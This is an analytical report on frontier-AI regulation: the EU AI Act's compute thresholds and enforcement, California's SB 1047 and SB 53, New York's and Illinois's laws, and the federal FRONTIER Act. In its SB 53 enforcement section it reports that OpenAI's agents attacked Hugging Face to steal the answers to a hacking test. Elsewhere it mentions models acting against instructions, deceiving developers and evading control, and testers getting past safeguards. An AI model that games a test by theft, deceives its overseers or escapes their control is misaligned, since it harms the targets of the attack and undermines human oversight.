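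The additional duties for models with systemic risk are more relevant to misuse. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes them in plain terms. Providers must:

- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to make it do harmful things;
- assess systemic risks and reduce them;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
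- protect the model against theft and misuse.

These duties begin with the main training run and last as long as the model is in use. They resemble what Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but the Act does not include the licence they considered for the highest-risk activities, so a provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks a provider must look for. Independent experts supplied some of this detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models have systemic risk.

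The few providers in the Act's tier for the most capable models must always consider CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to CSET. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds threats to fundamental rights. Manipulation fits less well in this tier because the influence campaigns that developers have caught so far did not need such capable models, though a much more persuasive model could change that.

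The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. The open-weight developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list either. The Act still applies to all of these companies, but the AI Office cannot use the Code as a ready-made standard for judging their compliance.

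### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to rise over time, so a model that qualified in 2024 might not qualify today. This makes the definition close to the moving "frontier" that Toner and Fist preferred.

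Deciding case by case whether each new model has high-impact capabilities would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. The Commission can then learn about a model before anyone can test or misuse it.

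A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It needs good evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The additional duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

A company cannot get a model out of the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, for example, would not be exempted because its public version refuses to write exploits. This rule is sensible because people can get around refusals, and a thief with the weights could remove them. But a company that had kept dangerous biology out of its training data would probably not get an exemption either, however well the filtering had worked.

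The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. The remaining criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. More users can mean more attempts at misuse, though a popular model isn't necessarily dangerous. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

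The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of EU legislation for details that lawmakers leave to the Commission. It is supposed to do so whenever the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original 10^25, and the 2025 guidelines appear to be unchanged. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026. According to the Commission, they postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

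### Calculating training compute

For a common type of large language model, the Commission accepts this approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For each token of training text, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust itself. Here are the results for a large and a small model, with the line used in the United States, which comes from a 2023 executive order, for comparison:

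| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above | Below |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Below | Below |

The small model is still above 10^23 FLOP, so its provider has the basic duties. The model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach the upper tier. The formula applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula overestimates their training compute.

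A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In one example, the Commission assumes that NVIDIA's H100 chip achieves half its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $11 million, which is far too much for most university groups and small firms but a small part of what a leading system now costs to develop. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error with either method, so the 405-billion-parameter model isn't a borderline case.

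The compute total includes more than the main training run. If a provider generates 100 practice answers that it keeps private and trains the model on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, or failed experiments that only taught its staff something. Excluding safety tests is helpful because a company near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to run fewer of them.

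### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main argument for such thresholds. It argues that compute does not measure danger well but is the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins. The figure is also easy to calculate, and the cloud company that supplied the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. Capability tests take time, and outsiders can check the results only if they have access to the model.

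Training compute also correlates with capability to some extent. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts data, and better prediction tends to bring greater ability. A developer who used less compute to avoid the rules would therefore usually end up with a less capable model, which would normally be less dangerous too.

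A compute threshold spares small developers. Training costs rise with compute, so the threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to test their models. A threshold based on the number of users would spare small developers less reliably, because a small company can have a popular product.

Heim and Koessler accept that direct risk estimates and capability tests would track danger more closely than training compute does. They reject them as a first filter only because such estimates and tests come too late or are too hard to carry out on every model.

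### What the threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If language models improved as fast as Pilz and colleagues found for image recognition, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP of training when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take only about 1.2 × 10^24 by December 2026, well below the Act's threshold.

Further training and better tools after the main run also make a model more capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained on 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained on 1 to 4 × 10^25. The Act counts the compute used for further training before release, but in 2024 that was usually only about 1 per cent of the main run. Heim and Koessler favoured leaving it out because they thought it impractical to measure.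 Developers have since begun to train models at length to reason through problems, so the share is probably higher now, and the EU's decision to count it looks better.

Distillation creates a bigger gap, because the Commission does not count the computation used to train the stronger "teacher" model. If the 405-billion-parameter model in the table wrote a trillion non-public tokens used to train the small one, the small model's provider would have to add the roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP spent generating them, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP spent training the teacher. The small model's total would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold. Counting the teacher's training would be difficult, because a provider that had distilled a rival's model would rarely know how much computation its training took.

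The rules for people who alter a model have a similar weakness. The Commission usually treats someone as the provider of an altered model only if the changes took more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a published model's safeguards takes far less. This gap may matter little in practice, since a criminal who removed them would be unlikely to notify the Commission.

A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses when it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one go. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match it by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Fort's scan of FreeBSD with a small model is a practical example. The user must pay for the extra computation each time, which limits large-scale misuse, although Fort's scan was cheap.

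The threshold can also cover too many models, as more and more of them cross it. Heim and Koessler found that leading developers had increased their training compute about fourfold each year since 2010. If that continued, a frontier model in December 2026 would take about 25 times as much compute as one in August 2024. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies also reach 10^25 FLOP with models that are far behind the best. They can apply for an exemption, but exemptions under the Act are meant for exceptional cases, and an office that has to examine many applications has less time for the most dangerous models.

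Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it, so it is unclear which way the Commission should move it. Heim and Koessler add that the right level also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can cope with an attack, neither of which has much to do with the technology.

Ansari summarises a broader critique made in 2024 by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker argued that governments assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability, which the evidence does not support. More compute does not always mean more risk, and much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training. If she is right, the Commission could not fix the problem by choosing a better threshold.

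### Testing the models that the filter selects

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant problems but misrepresents how existing laws use compute. In their view, a company that crosses a threshold should have to notify the government and test its model, and the results should determine the safeguards. A government could require some precautions from the start, as long as the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Ansari likewise considers thresholds useful for initial screening but not enough by themselves.

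The EU's rules mostly fit this description. The provider of a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP has to evaluate it, and the safeguards should be in proportion to the risks. Crossing the threshold doesn't block a release or require a particular filter. Hooker's objection would be much stronger against a law that banned models above a certain size.

But this reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary testing. Nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the mistake may be discovered only when someone misuses the model. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after learning about it. By then the weights may already be public, and an order to withdraw the model would not recall them.

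Governments could reduce this problem by testing models below the compute threshold themselves, the way AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2. There are hundreds of general-purpose models, so governments would have to concentrate on a few promising ones.

Another weakness is that providers do most of the risk assessment themselves, even for models above the threshold. Ansari cites a critic, Carey, who objects that the Act leaves private companies to make important decisions about what counts as a risk. OpenAI similarly wrote its own tiers and rated Astra itself. In the EU, however, a public body can demand the evidence, run its own tests and impose penalties.

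### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million.

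Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

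On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility in public in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission had a draft procedure for fines that would give it five years to impose one. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

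These steps put pressure on companies, but none of them is a penalty. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape the years that followed. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and suggested starting with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks just because there had been no visible warning.

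Staffing may limit how much the office can do. In July it had 145 employees, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The EU also faces political pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most companies with frontier models are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar reaction.

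Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain those models where that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. The delay matters little for closed models that companies retire before the deadline, but more for open-weight models, which people can keep using indefinitely.

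## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

The United States sorted models by training compute before the EU did. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. They had to report how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time.

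Because size was not the only concern, the order set a much lower line, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. If chips rent for $2 an hour, as in the earlier EU example, reaching the general line of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million. Reaching the biological line costs about $112,000, which many university laboratories could afford. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the 10^26 line but not the lower one for biology.

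### What SB 1047 would have required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, and both houses of California's legislature passed it by large majorities that August. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covers models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. At $2 an hour for chips, 10^26 FLOP of training costs about $100 million, so the two tests cover nearly the same models. As chips got cheaper, the cost test would have exempted a growing number of models above the compute threshold.

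Many of the duties would have applied before training began. Developers would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that included tests for severe risks. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

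The strictest rule prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill listed these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including attacks for which the model only gave precise instructions;
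- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The prohibition also took account of copies that other people had altered. This would have been hardest for developers of open-weight models, who would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do after removing the safeguards. That seems a fair requirement, given how easily testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. For a sufficiently capable model, however, a developer judging honestly might conclude that nobody should publish the weights.

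Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported the bill, while OpenAI and Yann LeCun opposed it. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting.

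Supporters had called the bill a light-touch measure that deliberately left small companies alone, and said the state could change the threshold later. This only partly answers Newsom's objection, because a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill itself fixed the cost threshold at $100 million. A model below that cost would have remained exempt however dangerous it was.

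Newsom's argument about small models is strongest for biological tools and weaker for hacking, at least so far, because the first models that could reliably build complete attacks were frontier models. The danger from small models is also a reason to add a rule for them, as Biden's order had done, rather than leave large ones without any. A better argument for the veto is that SB 1047 could have stopped a release, so misjudging which models were dangerous would have had serious consequences.

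### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) compared four things a law could measure: the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties, and its impact once people use it.

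The group thought general measures of a developer, such as its number of employees, were mostly a poor fit for the AI industry. It considered training compute the best measure of cost, but thought it worked better when combined with other measures. Results from risk tests and evidence of a model's effects after release looked promising for safety rules, but were hard to use in practice.

The report also set out the approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) recommends to other governments. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get the power to check their claims. Wiener already had a more modest bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and in July 2025 he expanded it along these lines (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

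### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the vetoed bill. That total includes compute from any later fine-tuning by the developer, and the definition has no cost threshold.

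Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | Basic facts and limits on use | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
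| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and follow its own framework, including the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous. The law does not let the state block a release or decide how safe a model must be. Such policies used to be voluntary, but breaking one can now bring a penalty. A company can still change its framework, even dropping a promise like Anthropic's old commitment to pause training, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

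The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a framework with exact test scores is easier to break than one that promises "appropriate safeguards". Outsiders can at least compare frameworks and criticise the vague ones.

SB 53 lets developers include the report on a new model in a system card, which leading developers already published. The main change is that they can no longer stop publishing this information when it becomes inconvenient. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

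### What counts as a catastrophe

In SB 53, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
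- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second condition leaves a large gap for misuse. A criminal who supervises a model as it attacks a power grid is providing human oversight, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, for example, human operators approved key steps. SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure if a model had helped by giving precise instructions. SB 53 covers help with weapons of mass destruction but mostly leaves out hacking directed by people, even though the evidence that frontier models help attackers is strongest for hacking.

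The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This is a marginal-risk test with a strict baseline. A company cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers, so many small increases in risk cannot accumulate in the way the Frontier Model Forum warned about. SB 1047's baseline was looser because it excluded information that ordinary people could readily get from any source except another covered model, and a small open-weight model could have counted as such a source.

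The law counts harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident, so thousands of separate frauds do not qualify, even together. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. These limits keep the law focused on rare disasters, but they also mean it provides little information about the misuse that people have recorded.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The four kinds of critical safety incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, access to or theft of the model's weights that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives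 its developer.

The rule on theft is hard to defend. If someone stole the weights of a model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities, its developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. By then the thief could have made many copies. Reporting the theft early would burden the company very little and could give defenders time to prepare.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities, or managers able to act, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments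 narrowed eligibility. An engineer without those duties could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but might have less protection when warning about a dangerous but legal practice.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

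The amendments removed the prohibition and brought most of the act into line with SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also defined large developers by the $500 million revenue test instead of by computing costs, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

New York kept some rules that are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", which makes it a little harder to write a vague framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and charge them fees to cover its costs. The department can also issue rules, so New York may be able to adapt to new models faster than California, where officials can recommend changes to the main definitions but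 only the legislature can make them.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two states. The main difference, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that large developers must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year.

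| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

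An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly audits, as SB 1047 had, but delayed them until 2030 because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without audits, enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's auditors should find some violations that these would miss. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework could approve a company whose framework is weak.

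The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $20 billion in annual worldwide revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws probably matter more to the largest developers than the fines in these three states.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

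The $500 million test is a step towards regulating companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed special rules for companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, regardless of how much compute any single model used. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues.

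One advantage of company-wide rules is that a company cannot escape them by training a model with less compute. Distillation and longer reasoning during use can both produce a capable model below a compute threshold, but the company would still be spending heavily. Company-wide rules also suit dangers that arise before a release or involve several models. If a thief steals a company's training methods, or an employee misuses an internal model, it makes little sense to ask only whether one released model crossed a threshold.

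Governments already regulate some businesses this way. Large banks have extra duties because their failure would harm everyone else, but regulators do not have to approve each loan. A spending or revenue test would also spare universities and start-ups, and a company would know in advance whether the rules applied to it.

But the test would miss a small company with a dangerous model. A biotechnology start-up might train a specialised biological model for less than $1 million, and a small team could distil a frontier model or alter an open-weight one. Newsom cited such cases in objecting to SB 1047, and a company test handles them even worse than a compute threshold with a separate threshold for biological models. The test would also miss an open-weight developer that spends less than the leaders but publishes a model only months behind theirs.

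Revenue is a worse measure than spending for deciding which developers must publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had nothing to sell would be exempt because it had no revenue, even if it trained one of the most capable models in the world. A spending test would include it, although research spending would be harder for outsiders to check than revenue.

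SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This keeps large companies with ordinary AI products out of the law, but a developer can escape them by staying below either threshold. A better law would cover developers that exceed either one and have a separate rule for biological models. It would cover more companies, so a government would need more staff to enforce it.

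### The first year of enforcement

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027, so the only record so far is California's. Companies submit their incident reports and risk summaries through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The public cannot request these documents, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so there is no public count of reported incidents. Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet.

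In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53, Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune*. It said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its *Preparedness Framework* had been ambiguous. A regulator can hardly punish a company for breaking a promise whose meaning is unclear, which is another reason for states to require precise frameworks.

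The limits of SB 53 became clearer after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Mission Local, about 700 of the company's AI agents joined the attack to try to steal the answers to a hacking test. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. The Institute for Law & AI similarly found that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply. It doubted that the fourth did, because the models would have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

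The same threshold applies when people misuse a model. A break-in at a real company that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion will usually go unreported. The state learns little from such a law until a disaster happens or a company volunteers the information, as OpenAI did here.

Both sides of the argument over SB 1047 have since moved towards stricter rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. SB 1047 would have covered more in this case, because its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. But its ban on risky releases may not have prevented the break-in, which happened during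 a test inside the company.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", which under state law means conduct that endangers the community. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Losing those profits could cost the company far more than SB 53's penalties. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

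Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has the same problem with models that act against instructions, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. If Bonta wins, companies will have a stronger reason to prevent harms too small for SB 53 to cover, but they will learn what the law requires only after something has gone wrong.

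In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law destroys trade secrets. The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

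California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue still identify the right models and companies. The legislature would then have to decide whether to change them, unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

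## The FRONTIER Act and proposals for binding tests

H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*, is the main bill in Congress that would override the state laws (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It would replace the states' rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones that are stricter in most respects, and would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, using or releasing a model.

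### Three sizes of developer

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold the states use. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A company has to meet the thresholds for both revenue and spending to enter a higher tier, and it keeps all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
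|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; send the government summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

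Obernolte told The Ripon Advance that the bill concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It would cover some companies that SB 53 exempts, because its revenue threshold of $50 million over three years is far lower than California's $500 million in one year. But a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier regardless of how much it spent.

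Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. They would also have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not require. A violation could cost $1 million for each day it continued.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, but it covers help with a "cyber weapon" as well as with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model's attack on a power grid would therefore no longer fall outside the law just because a criminal supervised it. However, the bill does not define "cyber weapon", and lawyers could argue for years over whether the term includes an exploit for a web browser.

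### Expected harm as a legal standard

Each year, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for every framework, so a company could not pass simply by promising little.

The licensed organisations would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This standard would write the expected-harm argument into federal law.

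The standard compares total benefits with total risk, so a model can pass without safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose a model brought benefits worth $20 billion a year and added 2,000 expected deaths. At $8.75 million per death, the figure Righetti used, the deaths would count as $17.5 billion, so the model would pass. It would pass even if a $10 million filter could have prevented half of those deaths. A better standard would also require any safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

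The organisations would report at least every six months. A developer would have 14 days to explain in writing how it would carry out any recommended fixes. The bill would fine a developer that failed to reply, but it sets no specific fine for failing to make the fixes. The Under Secretary could make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so much of the bill's effect would depend on who held that post.

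A company would choose its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry and lets the government revoke an assessor's licence if models that assessor approved turn out to be poorly protected. But the bill also makes assessors immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations might be willing to do the work without that immunity, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main check on careless assessments.

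The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. If officials used the full 180 days, the requirement would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. By comparison, open-weight models have recently needed about four to six months to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones.

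### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could act sooner, suspending or restricting a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, and could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger was imminent. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

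An order could be narrow, for example by suspending only one use of a model or requiring a particular safeguard. It would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, which is a sensible way to address distillation. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

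The word "imminent" fits poorly with the expected-harm argument. The AI ability in the forecasting survey added at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, but it would raise the chance of a major epidemic in any one month by only about 0.1 percentage points, and few people would call that imminent. A Secretary could read the bill's definition, "present or impending catastrophic risk", more broadly, since a risk can exist now even if the harm will probably never come. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so they might let the broad reading stand. Congress could settle this by applying the assessors' standard to these orders too.

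### The Great American AI Act draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. That draft also covered subjects such as the workforce, education and research. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have required large frontier developers to plan for risks before releasing new models. It would also have given CAISI, the government's testing centre, a formal legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

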